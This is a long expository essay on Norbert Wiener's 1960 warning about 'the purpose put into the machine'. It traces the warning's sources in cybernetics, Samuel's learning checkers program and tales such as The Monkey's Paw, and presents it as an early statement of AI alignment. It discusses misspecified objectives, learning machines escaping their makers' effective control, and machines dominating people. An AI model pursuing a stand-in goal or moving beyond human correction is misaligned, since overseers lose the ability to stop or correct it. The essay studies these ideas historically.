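# Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about the purpose put into the machine, and its use as a statement of the AI alignment problem

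## Wiener, feedback and his warnings before 1960

In May 1960 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published the essay *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in the journal Science. He wrote that people who start a machine they cannot effectively stop or correct had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. AI safety researchers now quote his sentence as an early statement of the value alignment problem, which is the problem of making a machine's goals match human values or intentions. The problem arises because designers must give a machine its goal in some definite form, such as a formula, a score or a set of examples, and that form may leave out things they care about.

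Popular writers have also taken up Wiener, as the title of Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* suggests. But he had drafted or published most of the 1960 warning between 1947 and 1954, and much of it was about generals and factory owners more than machines. The earlier versions also make clearer what he meant by "purpose", a word he had helped define for engineers during the war.

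Wiener (1894–1964) was a child prodigy. Technology and Society's *Reintroducing Wiener* opens with a 1906 page from a New York newspaper that billed him, at eleven, as the most remarkable boy in the world. He took his Harvard doctorate at nineteen and joined MIT in 1919, where he became professor of mathematics, according to the biographical note in the 1989 reprint of his *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). During the Second World War he worked on fire control, the aiming of guns. Because a shell takes time to climb, an anti-aircraft gunner has to aim at where the aeroplane will be when the shell arrives. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* describes how Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device, the anti-aircraft predictor, that would calculate this position by extrapolating from tracking data.

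The predictor mattered more as a model than as a weapon. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994) describes how Wiener came to see it as a model of the enemy airman's mind, then of the Allied gunner's, and then of the workings of human nerve and muscle generally. After the war he named the resulting science in its founding text, *Cybernetics* (1948), whose subtitle defines the subject as control and communication in the animal and the machine.

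### Feedback and "purpose"

The central idea of cybernetics is feedback, which means correcting an action while it is under way by comparing its results with the goal. A person reaching for a glass of water sees and feels how far the hand still has to go, and moves the arm to reduce that distance, without working out beforehand how hard each muscle should pull.

Feedback can increase an error if the corrections are too large. Suppose the hand is 10 centimetres short of the glass. If each correction removes half of the remaining error, the gap shrinks to 5 centimetres, then 2.5, and so on towards zero. If each correction is two and a half times the error, the hand lands 15 centimetres beyond the glass, then 22.5 centimetres short of it, and gets further away with every attempt. In general, a correction of k times the error multiplies the error by (1 − k), so the error shrinks only if k is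 between 0 and 2.

Wiener and Bigelow, with the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, recognised this pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain. Such a patient can sit still, but when he carries a glass to his mouth, his hand swings wider and wider until the water spills. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) suggested in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

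Their larger aim was to make "purpose" respectable as a scientific term. They proposed to study any object, living or not, only through its inputs and outputs, leaving its inner structure aside. They called behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. They conceded that "may be interpreted" is vague, and relied on examples to show that the distinction was still useful. A clock has a use, but its movement doesn't tend towards a final state, so its behaviour is orderly but not purposeful. A torpedo that homes on its target does have such a state, and so does a snake striking at a frog, though the strike is too fast for any signal from the frog to alter it once it has begun. Rosenblueth and colleagues kept the old philosophical word "teleological" for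 purposeful behaviour that is corrected along the way by signals from the goal.

The three men traced the concept of purpose to the human awareness of acting voluntarily, but their definition does not require awareness, so calling a torpedo purposeful does not imply that it is conscious. They also set aside the older notion of a final cause that acts backwards in time.

MIT engineers later demonstrated the idea with a three-wheeled cart that had two photocells, an amplifier and a motor on the tiller. Wiener described the cart in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. In one setting it steered towards light, and they called it the Moth. With one electrical output reversed it steered away from light, and they called it the Bedbug. When they turned the amplification up too far, it lurched from side to side like the patient with the glass.

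The cart is useful background for the 1960 sentence. A person set its purpose by choosing the direction of a single signal, and the feedback worked equally well either way. A feedback loop measures the distance from the goal but not whether the goal is sensible, so better feedback only makes the machine more reliable at reaching whatever goal its makers gave it.

Wiener thought that a machine could find some purposes for itself. In *Progress and Entropy*, a chapter in the revised edition of the same book, he described a higher kind of feedback, in which past results change a whole policy of behaviour and not just the next movement. He called a machine with this ability a learning machine. He also praised the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby for the idea of a randomly built mechanism that finds a purpose through learning, and added that a machine designed merely to avoid breaking down will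 usually look for purposes it can fulfil. In the same chapter he complained that words like "life", "purpose" and "soul" were "grossly inadequate to precise scientific thinking", so the 1943 definition had evidently not settled the meaning of "purpose" for him.

### Weapons, factories and their owners

The atomic bombings of 1945 turned Wiener against the institutions he had worked for. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, he decided from then on to have nothing to do with government or industry. A research scientist working on controlled missiles at an aircraft company later asked him for a copy of a wartime paper. Wiener refused, and The Atlantic Monthly printed his refusal in January 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels*.

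Wiener argued that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, handing over scientific information was no longer necessarily innocent, because spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. In his view, the scientists who built the bomb had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they were least inclined to trust with it. He thought guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would not protect civilians at home. He knew his refusal was a gesture, since the paper belonged to the government and the company could get it elsewhere with some effort. Still, he did not expect to publish anything further that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

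In the letter, Wiener objected to what the owners of guided missiles intended to do with them. A missile that works does what its owners intend, and the letter contains nothing about machines with mistaken goals.

He was equally distrustful of industry. In a passage of *Cybernetics* now online as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (1948), he explained that a fast computing machine could act as the central nervous system of an automatic plant, with photocells and thermometers supplying its input and motors carrying out its output. Some people hoped that a better understanding of man and society would outweigh the concentration of power that such work contributed to. Wiener called this "a very slight hope" in 1947.

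In August 1949 Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, after a leading industrial corporation asked him whether it should go into control mechanisms. He was sure the technical answer was to build a small, cheap, fast computer, feed it instrument readings, let it drive output shafts, and feed the shafts' positions back into it. He described this design to Reuther instead of recommending it to the company. In *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), he wrote that such apparatus would undoubtedly lead to the factory without employees, and that under existing owners the unemployment could "only be disastrous".

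Wiener had turned the company down, but he saw that this achieved little, because other people would soon propose so obvious a method. So he offered Reuther a choice. The union could start producing such machines early and secure the profits for an organisation that served labour, or it could try to have the ideas suppressed altogether. Wiener would support either course and wanted no payment. If Reuther was not interested, Wiener would have to look for an industrial group with a decent labour policy, though he knew of none honest enough and strong enough to keep control of the results. That fallback suggests his break with industry was less complete than the New York Review essay implies. He also mentioned that he had approached the unions before, without success.

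Wiener also told Reuther to expect a critical situation in ten to twenty years, or large-scale unemployment within two if a war drew workers into the services. He repeated the estimate of ten to twenty years in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. There he argued that an automatic machine, whatever one thinks about its feelings, is the economic equivalent of a slave, and that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept the conditions of slave labour. Because the new machines replaced low-level judgment as well as muscle, he thought clerks were as exposed as assembly workers. He exempted the corner grocery and the corner garage, and thought farm labourers had some protection because crops, ground and weather vary so much. Elsewhere he expected unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke". He told the press much the same, predicting a "decade or more of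 ruin and despair", according to a Brooklyn Daily Eagle report of August 1950 reprinted on the blog Afflictor.

American workers suffered nothing comparable to the 1930s in the twenty years after Wiener forecast a decade of ruin, and Afflictor introduces the old report by remarking that the vision was never realised, "until maybe now". Wiener had admitted that the timing was largely an economic matter on which he was no expert. In the 1954 edition he also reported two large meetings with business managers, many of whom had struck him as aware of the social dangers, and said that he was less pessimistic than when the book first came out. But he did not give up the forecast, and in God and Golem, Inc., his last book, he described unemployment from automation as "no longer conjectural".

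### "The Machine Age"

In both the missile letter and the factory forecast, a few people get what they want from a machine and others suffer for it. In 1949 Wiener also wrote that the people giving the orders might themselves regret the result.

That year Lester Markel, the Sunday editor of the New York Times, invited him to describe what the ultimate machine age would be like. *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (Markoff, 2013) reports that Markel disliked the first draft and asked for another. Wiener sent one, but the paper then wanted the first draft back so that it could combine the two. By then Wiener was in Mexico and the first draft was in his office, and he dropped the project. Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar, found the second draft in the MIT archives in December 2012, and the Times printed excerpts in May 2013. The archives have put an eight-page typescript online as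 *The Machine Age* (1949).

Much of the essay covers the same ground as the letter to Reuther. Near the end, Wiener added that the machines will do what people ask of them and not "what we ought to ask them to do". He thought folk tales were a better guide to this problem than sociologists' books. The sages of past ages agreed, he wrote, that people with the power to do whatever they want are more likely to use it wrongly than rightly, and stupidly than intelligently. His modern example was *The Monkey's Paw*, W. W. Jacobs's story of a father who wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

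The fault in this case lies in the request, which omits something the person asking took for granted, so a machine that carries it out perfectly is dangerous.

Wiener then raised nearly the opposite difficulty. Engineers could build a machine that learns by letting its own performance and outside signals rewrite its "taping", his word for its program. He warned that each degree of independence people gave such a machine would be "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes", and that the genie would not willingly go back into the bottle. A machine with no latitude will carry out a badly chosen request to the letter, but one given latitude to avoid this may also depart from a well-chosen request. Wiener offered no technical remedy in the excerpts the Times printed. He asked for humility, and held that only a humanity capable of awe could control what it was opening up.

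This contains most of the 1960 warning, eleven years earlier, but hardly anyone can have read it before 2013. In the 1950s, the public could instead read his book *The Human Use of Human Beings*.

### The genie, the paw and the governing machine

The book has two editions, and the differences matter for dating its contents. In the first, published in 1950, Wiener wrote that he meant the book as a protest against the "inhuman use of human beings". The historian Steve Heims, who introduced the 1989 reprint, reports that the 1954 edition is more philosophical and less political and drops most of the criticism of America from the closing pages, though several chapters are essentially unchanged. The closing pages of the 1950 edition already contain Wiener's complaint that Americans worship know-how at the expense of "know-what". The reports of his meetings with managers and the references to Ashby's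 1952 book must have been added in the 1954 edition.

The passages closest to the 1960 sentence, on the genie, the monkey's paw and a machine for governing, are harder to date. They appear in the 1954 text, which is the source of the wording below, but the ideas in them are older. The review that suggested the governing machine appeared in 1948, the paw and the genie are in the 1949 draft, and Wiener offered Reuther the relevant chapters of the forthcoming book as a fuller statement of his views on automation. Readers in 1950 may well have seen some version of these passages.

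The idea of a governing machine came from Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar who reviewed *Cybernetics* in Le Monde in December 1948. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner* that would gather data on production, markets and opinion, combine them with the average psychology of human beings, and compute the most probable course of events. If human affairs resemble the games that the mathematician John von Neumann had analysed, the state that owned such a machine would be the best-informed player in every game. It could then offer everyone else a choice between immediate ruin and planned co-operation. Dubarle did not think this was near, because he saw human affairs as games with incomplete rules that shift as people react to the results. He thought these games could become stable enough to compute if a skilled player kept the mass of players ignorant, or if the mass willingly left their decisions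 to a privileged few.

Wiener quoted him at length and replied that the danger to society comes "from what man makes of" the machine. He feared that some people would use governing machines to tighten their hold on the rest, or that leaders would govern by techniques as narrow as if a machine had devised them. He thought something of the sort was already happening on both sides of the Cold War, among the groups of men who made policy by the theory of games. He did not fear that the governing machine would take control by itself, because it was "far too crude and imperfect" and had less than a thousandth of a human being's independent purposive behaviour. This view is perhaps surprising from someone whom later writers cast as the first AI alarmist.

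That is close to the position of the 1947 letter. A few pages later, he returned to the other worry. He defined know-what as the ability to determine what our purposes are to be, and illustrated the lack of it with an engineer who bought an expensive player piano and was fascinated by the mechanism but not particularly interested in the music. He warned that a society that lacked know-what would accept decisions from machines without asking much about the principles behind them. It would end up like the father in Jacobs's story, or the fisherman who let an angry genie out of its bottle.

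Wiener now used the two tales to describe two types of machine. A decision-making machine that cannot learn is like the paw. Wiener wrote that it will be "completely literal-minded", doing exactly what its users asked for without accounting for what they left unsaid. A machine that can learn is like the genie, and nothing obliges it to decide as people would have decided, or in ways they would find acceptable. People cannot shift responsibility for the outcome onto either type of machine. Wiener advised that nobody should let a literal-minded machine decide human conduct without first examining the laws of its action and knowing fully that it will work on acceptable principles.

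Wiener gave the example of a chess-playing machine that learns. Its engineers can fix the rules of chess as constraints that learning cannot change, or include them only as statistical preferences that learning may wear away. In the second design, the machine may change "without notice" from one that plays chess into one that does something else entirely. He added that a poor choice of opponents to learn from might more or less ruin even a well-made machine. The trouble in this example comes from what the machine learns later, not from a wrongly stated purpose, so being careful about one's wishes would not prevent it.

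Wiener extended the warning to organisations. He argued that bureaus, armies and corporations that use people as cogs are also machines, and as deadly as those made of steel. He said that anyone who entrusts decisions to them will not get the right answers without asking the right questions.

### What remained for 1960

By 1954, Wiener had published warnings about machines that follow instructions literally, learning machines that make decisions their makers would not, and the military use of game theory. He had also argued that people should not use their apparatus to escape responsibility. But he did not yet have a reason to treat the machines themselves as an urgent problem. He thought it was too early for a chess machine that learned, although he expected one before long, and he was reassured by how crude existing devices were. His safeguard against literal-minded machines was to inspect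 their principles before using them, which assumed that people would have enough time and understanding to do so.

Wiener put his argument to a gathering of scientists in 1959 and published it in Science the next year. The journal printed it under a line stating that learning machines "may develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers". He had scarcely mentioned speed in his earlier warnings. Speed affects intervention, which means a human stopping or redirecting a machine in time to prevent harm. Intervention requires both the means to act and the information to know that one should. With his earlier example of the genie that would not go back into its bottle, Wiener had hinted that people could lose the means. In 1960 he added that they might understand too late what the machine was doing, even if they could still switch it off. His advice to be sure of the purpose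 beforehand was for machines that people could not effectively interfere with.

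## The argument of the 1960 essay, step by step

Wiener first gave the essay as a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959, to the Committee on Science in the Promotion of Human Welfare, at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). The version printed in the AAAS's journal, Science, takes up less than four pages, and the sentence that AI researchers now quote is on the last page. Much of what precedes it is about board games, which gave Wiener his evidence that a machine could already do things its designer had not foreseen.

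### "Nothing can come out of the machine"

Wiener started from an opinion he attributed to the man in the street, that machines cannot be original. People usually say that "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into it". He observed that they often took this to mean that a machine must stay subject to its makers, who can interfere with it or change its policy at any time. He rejected the whole attitude. The claim about interference matters more for safety, and it doesn't follow from the claim about originality, because everything a machine does might come from its design and the designer might still find out too late what it was going to do.

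Wiener thought this attitude had led people to dismiss Samuel Butler, the English novelist who predicted that machines might take control of mankind. Butler wrote his article *Darwin Among the Machines* in 1863, according to the notes in the Fermat's Library copy of Wiener's essay. The machines of Butler's time supplied only power, but by 1960 machines also did some thinking and communicating. Wiener complained that the public had not changed its view of them.

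Wiener's thesis was that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this may make them both effective and dangerous. He conceded that people may in principle be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they build "sooner or later". But understanding it may take them longer than the machine takes to do its work, and he would not promise that they would manage it within any given number of years or generations.

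Wiener's argument also applies to machines that are no more intelligent than people. A machine that is much faster and more precise than its makers over a limited range may complete its task long before anyone has worked out how it did so. People can still criticise such a machine, but their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He concluded that our understanding of machines should develop at the same pace as their performance.

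He compared the situation to driving. A car travelling at 90 kilometres an hour covers 25 metres every second. A driver who takes one second to react to a wall 20 metres away will therefore hit it before touching the brake, even if the brakes work perfectly and the driver knows how to use them.

### How Samuel's checkers program learned

For a real machine that had outplayed its designer, Wiener turned to checkers (draughts) and the program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM.

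He first set aside the theory of games that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had published in 1944. In that theory a player chooses the best move against the opponent's best reply, against the best answer to that reply, and so on to the end of the game. People can do this for ticktacktoe. For checkers, Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), estimated that a complete search would involve perhaps 10⁴⁰ choices of moves, and would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per billionth of a second. (Researchers did eventually solve the game, by less exhaustive means, in 2007. The Fermat's Library notes mention that it took 18 years of computing, and that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.)

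Wiener also doubted that perfect play is the best policy against an imperfect opponent. Nelson could be bold because he knew from past battles how inexperienced the continental navies were. If he had assumed that they would always find the best strategy, he would have faced a long and indecisive conflict. Napoleon similarly knew how rigid the Austrian general Wurmser was. Good players therefore learn their policy from a record of earlier games, and Wiener saw no reason why a machine should not do the same. Because nobody writes such a policy in advance, it can surprise the person who built the machine.

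Samuel's program gave each board position a score. It measured features such as mobility and control of the centre, always as a difference between the two sides, then multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The weights can decide which move a machine makes. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener gave the example of a machine that weights command of the board, mobility and number of pieces in the ratio 10:3:2, when its maker might have chosen 9:4:4. To take an invented case, suppose one move gains a unit of command, and another gains two units of mobility and one piece. With the 10:3:2 weights, the moves score 10 and 8, so the machine makes the first. With 9:4:4, they score 9 and 12, so it makes the second.

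Samuel's program looked ahead, usually at least three moves and never more than twenty, and scored the positions it reached. It then worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always choose the move worst for the machine. Wiener's remark that von Neumann's theory had "no very close relation" to the way such machines play is therefore an overstatement. The program followed von Neumann's rule within the few moves it could search. It had to estimate how good the positions were where the search stopped, and experience could improve those estimates.

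Samuel tried two methods of learning. In rote learning, the program stored about 53,000 positions it had met, along with their scores. Each score already came from a search several moves deep, so when a new three-move search ended at a stored position, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. It learned to play the opening well, and Samuel rated it a "better-than-average novice".

In his other method, learning by generalisation, the program adjusted its weights, and this is the kind of learning that Wiener described. Samuel had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Beta kept the same weights throughout a game, while Alpha changed its own after each move, roughly as follows:

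1. Alpha saved its score for the current position.
2. At its next turn it looked ahead and compared the new score with the saved one. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low.
3. For each feature it kept a running average, C, of how well the feature's contribution had agreed in sign with the error. The rule was C(new) = C(old) + (s − C(old))/N, where s is +1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement. N began at 16 and rose in stages to 256, so that a single move had less and less effect.
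4. It gave the largest weight to the feature with the largest average and scaled the others down in powers of two. A feature averaging 0.2, for example, would get an eighth of the weight of one averaging 0.6.
5. It dropped features that repeatedly came last and tried others from a reserve list. At any time it used 16 out of 38.

If Alpha won the game, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too often, usually three times, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero to get it unstuck.

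Wiener described a slightly different process, in which the machine stops between games to work out which weighting best fits the games it had won. Samuel's program learned mostly during the game, from the difference between its earlier and later estimates, and the result was used mainly to determine whether Beta would copy Alpha.

Samuel pointed out a flaw in this method in a footnote. If the aim is for the current score to match the score a few moves later, a program could succeed perfectly by counting the squares on the board, a number that never changes and has no bearing on who is winning. To prevent this, he made the program include one more feature, the difference in the number of pieces, which learning could not alter. He fixed its sign himself and described it as "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". With the sign reversed, the program would play give-away checkers,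 in which players try to lose their pieces, and learning would make it better at losing them.

This is about as simple as the purpose put into a machine can be. Samuel had to get that sign right, but he did not need to know what weights the program would end up with. Whether the MIT cart sought or avoided light likewise depended on its makers, but Samuel's machine also improved with practice at whatever he had asked for.

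Samuel's checkers program improved quickly. In the first test series of 28 games, it played extremely poorly for the first seven, but some fairly good amateurs who played it during games 15 to 21 called it "tricky but beatable". Samuel claimed that in 8 or 10 hours of machine time the program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it. Wiener gave the figure as 10 to 20 hours in the essay and as "a day or so" in God and Golem, Inc., where he added that Samuel was no expert and could beat the program again after some further instruction and practice. After 28 games, however, the program still could not win an endgame with two kings against one in a double corner. Wiener thought machines were generally weak in endgames because they used the same strategy at every stage of play, and that a separate round of learning for the endgame could cure this.

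Wiener concluded that learning machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. The evidence supports this only in a limited sense. Samuel could not foresee his checkers program's moves or weights, but he had written its list of features, he could return it to an earlier condition by hand, and the worst he risked was losing a game. In a reply that September, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he denied that machines had any will of their own.

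Wiener's later defence, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, was that the designer had built in the machine's unexpected intelligence "in one sense", but had not foreseen all its habits, or he would have beaten it easily. That isn't quite enough, because a calculator beats its designer at long multiplication and nobody thinks it original. The weights are better evidence, because no one knew what they would be until the program had found them. Samuel himself came to think little of how it found them, and in a draft epilogue to his checkers papers, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he called the improvement "more a triumph of brute speed than an indication of any essential merit". This does little to weaken Wiener's argument that speed was enough to cause the trouble.

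### Levels of policy and the clever slave

Wiener then ranked policies by level. The lowest level is tactics, then strategy, then the general considerations behind the strategy, and then the question of how much of the past is still relevant. At this last level, a chess theorist may ignore old games because theory has advanced, or revive an old line because a fashion has ended. Each level requires studying a longer record than the one below it. Wiener compared the levels to Bertrand Russell's logical types, which separate classes from classes of classes, and thought that searching for the best policy at all levels at once would lead to "nothing but confusion".

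Wiener assigned a machine with fixed weights to the lowest type, and one whose policy improved with learning, like Samuel's, to the next. He saw no specific limit to how far engineers could continue this progression. He thought the brain would remain better at some level for a long time, though that level might keep moving upwards. Friends of his expected machines to play master chess within 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make his own prediction. According to the Fermat's Library notes, it took roughly 23 years.

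Each added level of programming takes the designer further from the machine's individual decisions. When a machine with fixed weights makes a bad move, its programmer can trace the move to a weight he chose. With a learning machine, he must also trace that weight to the games that produced it. Wiener wrote that such programming removes from the designer's mind "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which the machine reaches its conclusions. His concern extended beyond board games, since he expected that learning machines might one day control the button in a push-button war.

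Wiener next compared the machine to a slave. He had made the comparison on economic grounds in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, but here he considered the owner's position. He wrote that slavery is self-contradictory as well as cruel. The owner wants a slave who is intelligent enough to help him but also subservient, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener supposed that many Greek philosophers enslaved by less intelligent Romans must have dominated their masters' actions instead of obeying their wishes. He thought that, similarly, as machines became more efficient and worked at a higher psychological level, the catastrophe Butler had foreseen, in which machines dominate people, came nearer.

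Wiener gave no proof beyond the example, which can be read in two ways. In the first, the Greek had wishes of his own from before he was enslaved, and his intelligence let him act on them. The essay doesn't establish that a machine would have such wishes, so on this reading the comparison assumes what it needs to show. But the Greek could also have dominated his master without disobeying any order, if the master relied on his advice and couldn't check it. This reading requires only that one party understands much more than the other, which is what Wiener had just said about learning machines and their designers. It is a more modest claim, because a master who depends on good advice may be no worse off for it, although he couldn't tell if the advice turned bad.

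### Ataxia and the bottle factory

Wiener generalized his point about ignorance with a comparison from neurology. He wrote that human action is feedback action, so avoiding a disaster requires information as well as the power to act.

A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but he cannot stand up because he gets too little feedback from his muscles and tendons to know exactly what position he is in or whether he is about to fall. The cerebellar patient who spills the glass of water, by contrast, corrects his movements badly. Ataxia, in Wiener's view, "can be quite as much of a deprivation as paralysis". In this comparison, an off switch is like a sound muscle. When a machine handles its incoming data faster than people can follow, they may own a working switch and still "not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

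Along with the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt from an enormous stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In today's terms, productivity was a misspecified objective, a goal that differs from what the machine's makers or users want.

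Wiener gave no figures, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day and sells 60,000, so the unsold stock grows by 40,000 a day. If a million unsold bottles are enough to bankrupt the owner, he has 25 days to find out and stop the line. With the same off switch, an owner who receives weekly reports can stop the line at 280,000 unsold bottles, while one who receives his first report after 180 days finds 7.2 million and is already bankrupt.

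Faster machinery shortens the time he has. If he installs a plant that makes a million bottles a day and demand stays at 60,000, the surplus grows by 940,000 a day. It passes a million in just over a day and reaches 6.58 million by the first weekly report. The reports that protected him in the old factory are just as frequent and accurate in the new one, but they arrive too late. This is why Wiener wanted our understanding of machines to keep pace with their performance.

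The owner can also change the goal. If the program counts only bottles sold, the extra 40,000 a day don't count toward the goal, and he doesn't need a report to catch them. Somebody still has to collect sales figures, but for the program rather than the owner. The new goal also leaves things out, such as costs, so the program would favour selling bottles at a loss if that sold more of them. An owner who stopped reading reports because he trusted the goal would have to be certain that he had forgotten nothing else.

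The factory is a better example of missing information than of speed. A person can easily keep up with a bottling line, and an owner who walked through his warehouse would have seen the problem within weeks.

### The sentence, clause by clause

After the factory example and more tales of magic that carries out requests literally, Wiener stated a general rule: when two agencies "essentially foreign to each other" work towards a common purpose but communicate incompletely about it, people must expect unsatisfactory results. His famous sentence comes next.

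The warning applies when we use "a mechanical agency" to achieve our purposes and "cannot efficiently interfere" with its operation once we have started it. The word "efficiently" excludes interference that comes too late to help. The owner of the bottle factory can always shut it down, but doing so after it has ruined him is not efficient interference.

Wiener attributed this inability to the action being "so fast and irrevocable". A bank can reverse a mistaken payment however quickly its computer made it. When engineers flood a valley behind a new dam, nobody may be able to undo the result, but the water rises slowly enough for people to object. If an action is both fast and irrevocable, people can neither stop it in time nor undo it afterwards. Wiener wrote that "we have not the data to intervene before the action is complete", so the people using the machine, like the ataxic patient,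 lack data rather than strength.

Wiener then gave his advice, which was to be "quite sure" that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one "we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He wanted people to know beforehand that the purpose was right, so one that just happened to be right was not enough. People accept an imitation because it resembles the original. For example, in an ordinary year a factory that makes more bottles also makes more money, so the owner has no occasion to ask which of the two he told the machine to pursue.

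In this sentence, Wiener allowed either of two safeguards, timely intervention or a correct purpose. He insisted on certainty about the purpose only where people could not intervene in time. The purpose still matters where they can. The factory owner stayed solvent because of the weekly report, but he was left with 280,000 bottles that he could not sell.

Wiener named only speed and irrevocability as obstacles to correction in the sentence. His advice would apply equally if the machine had no off switch, or if the people in charge had lost access to it, because they could not correct the machine in those cases either.

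Wiener relied on a distinction between a machine's purpose and its policy without spelling it out. In Samuel's program, for example, Samuel put in the sign of the piece advantage, and learning produced the weights. Without this distinction, the phrase "put into the machine" would seem to conflict with the essay's opening, which attacked the idea that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in.

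The essay also gives no method for becoming "quite sure" of a purpose, and the rule about foreign agencies suggests that checking would be hard. A strict reader might conclude that people should not start such a machine. The words "if we use" leave that option open, and Wiener had taken it in 1947 when he refused to help with guided missiles, but he did not recommend it in 1960.

### Time scales

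The essay continues for several paragraphs after the sentence, under the heading "Time Scales". Wiener named the difference in speed between man and machine as one of the chief causes of danger from learning machines, since the two "do not gear together without serious difficulties". He added that the same sort of problem arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever is faster.

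Samuel had seen a small case of this in his own program. In early experiments, it compared new scores with scores saved before its latest change of weights. The corrections were therefore based on an estimate that was one pair of moves out of date, and the program began to oscillate. Samuel likened the effect to the instability that long delays cause in an electrical feedback loop.

In Wiener's final example, the human being is the fast partner and science is the slow one. He described science as a process of communication and control by which people come to understand and control matter over the long term, and in which fifty years are like a day in an individual's life. A scientist can therefore see only a small part of the process he works in. He may believe that science serves the human ends he cares about, but he ought to keep re-examining that belief. He can do so only in part, because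 it requires him to look ahead in history.

Wiener called the difficulties between man and machine "quasi-moral" and this one "much more directly moral". He used the labels somewhat loosely, since he had called the slave problem a moral one a page earlier. Scientists may hold that incomplete knowledge is better than no knowledge. But Wiener argued that this does not mean "the faster we rush ahead to employ the new powers for action", the better, because a belief about the value of knowledge does not settle how quickly people should act on it.

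Wiener asked scientists to use the full strength of their imagination to examine where the full use of new techniques might lead. This is close to his advice about machines, since a person who will not live to see the results, and so cannot correct them, has to think about the purpose at the start. When people take up a discovery slowly, the shortness of a single career arguably matters less than he implied, because later scientists can correct what earlier ones got wrong. That argument is much weaker for the atomic bomb, which the United States used less than seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission.

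## Magic tales and nuclear war games in God and Golem, Inc.

The most serious case in Wiener's 1960 essay, a page before the famous sentence, is a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear missiles. He returned to that machine three times in the next four years: in a chapter for the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961), in the book *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), and in a magazine interview published less than a month before his death. Each time he compared it with magic that grants exactly what people ask for.

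*God and Golem, Inc.* is a short book about points where cybernetics bears on religion. Wiener adapted it from lectures at Yale in January 1962 and a seminar at Royaumont, near Paris, that summer. It won a National Book Award the year after he died, according to The Marginalian's *Moral Wisdom in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The golem is the clay figure that Rabbi Löw of Prague brought to life in legend, and Wiener considered the machine its modern counterpart. He asked whether a creator can play a serious game against his own creature, as God does against the Devil in the Book of Job. Samuel had played against his own checkers program and, for a while, lost to it.

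In God and Golem, Inc., Wiener remarked that a goal-seeking mechanism will not necessarily seek our goals unless we design it to do so. This is the closest the book comes to his sentence about the purpose put into the machine, which does not appear in it. He explained the idea mostly through three stories, all of which he had also used in 1960.

### The apprentice, the paw and the genie

In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a sorcerer goes out and leaves a boy to fetch water. The boy is lazy and remembers part of a spell, so he makes the broom do it. (Wiener had some sympathy for this and compared the apprentice with the boy who tended Newcomen's steam engine and tied the valve string to a moving part, which led to the automatic valve gear.) The broom fills the tub and keeps going, and the boy does not know the words to stop it. In the 1961 version he breaks the broom over his knee,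 and then both halves fetch water until the sorcerer returns, just in time.

The boy gets the water he wanted but has no way to stop the supply, and the remedy he improvises makes things worse. Wiener added in 1960 that if the boy had needed to look up the stopping spell in his master's books, he might have drowned before he found it. The boy's order was also incomplete. If he had told the broom to stop when the tub was full, he would not have needed the stopping spell, but he would have had to think of that before he started. Someone who knows the stopping spell can correct an order he has not thought through.

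*The Monkey's Paw*, the W. W. Jacobs story that Wiener had cited since 1949, has no such second chance. An Indian holy man has given a dried paw the power to grant three wishes to each of three owners. The first owner used his last wish to ask for death. The second, a sergeant-major, will not describe his experiences and wants to burn the paw, but his host rescues it and wishes for £200. Soon a man from the company that employs the host's son arrives to say that the son has died in the factory's machinery. The company accepts no responsibility but offers the family £200 as consolation. The parents wish their son back. When they hear knocking at the door, the father uses the last wish to send the visitor away.

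The £200 is therefore what a factory pays for a worker killed by its machines. In 1960, 1961 and 1964, Wiener mentioned the company's refusal to accept responsibility, but he never commented on it. The detail fits his strong distrust of factory owners.

He used the story to illustrate an unstated condition. The father assumed that nobody would think he wanted money at the cost of his son's life, so he didn't say so. Magic of this kind, Wiener wrote, carries out the request as spoken, whatever the person meant by it or "should have asked for". (The computer scientist Stuart Russell later made the same point with King Midas.)

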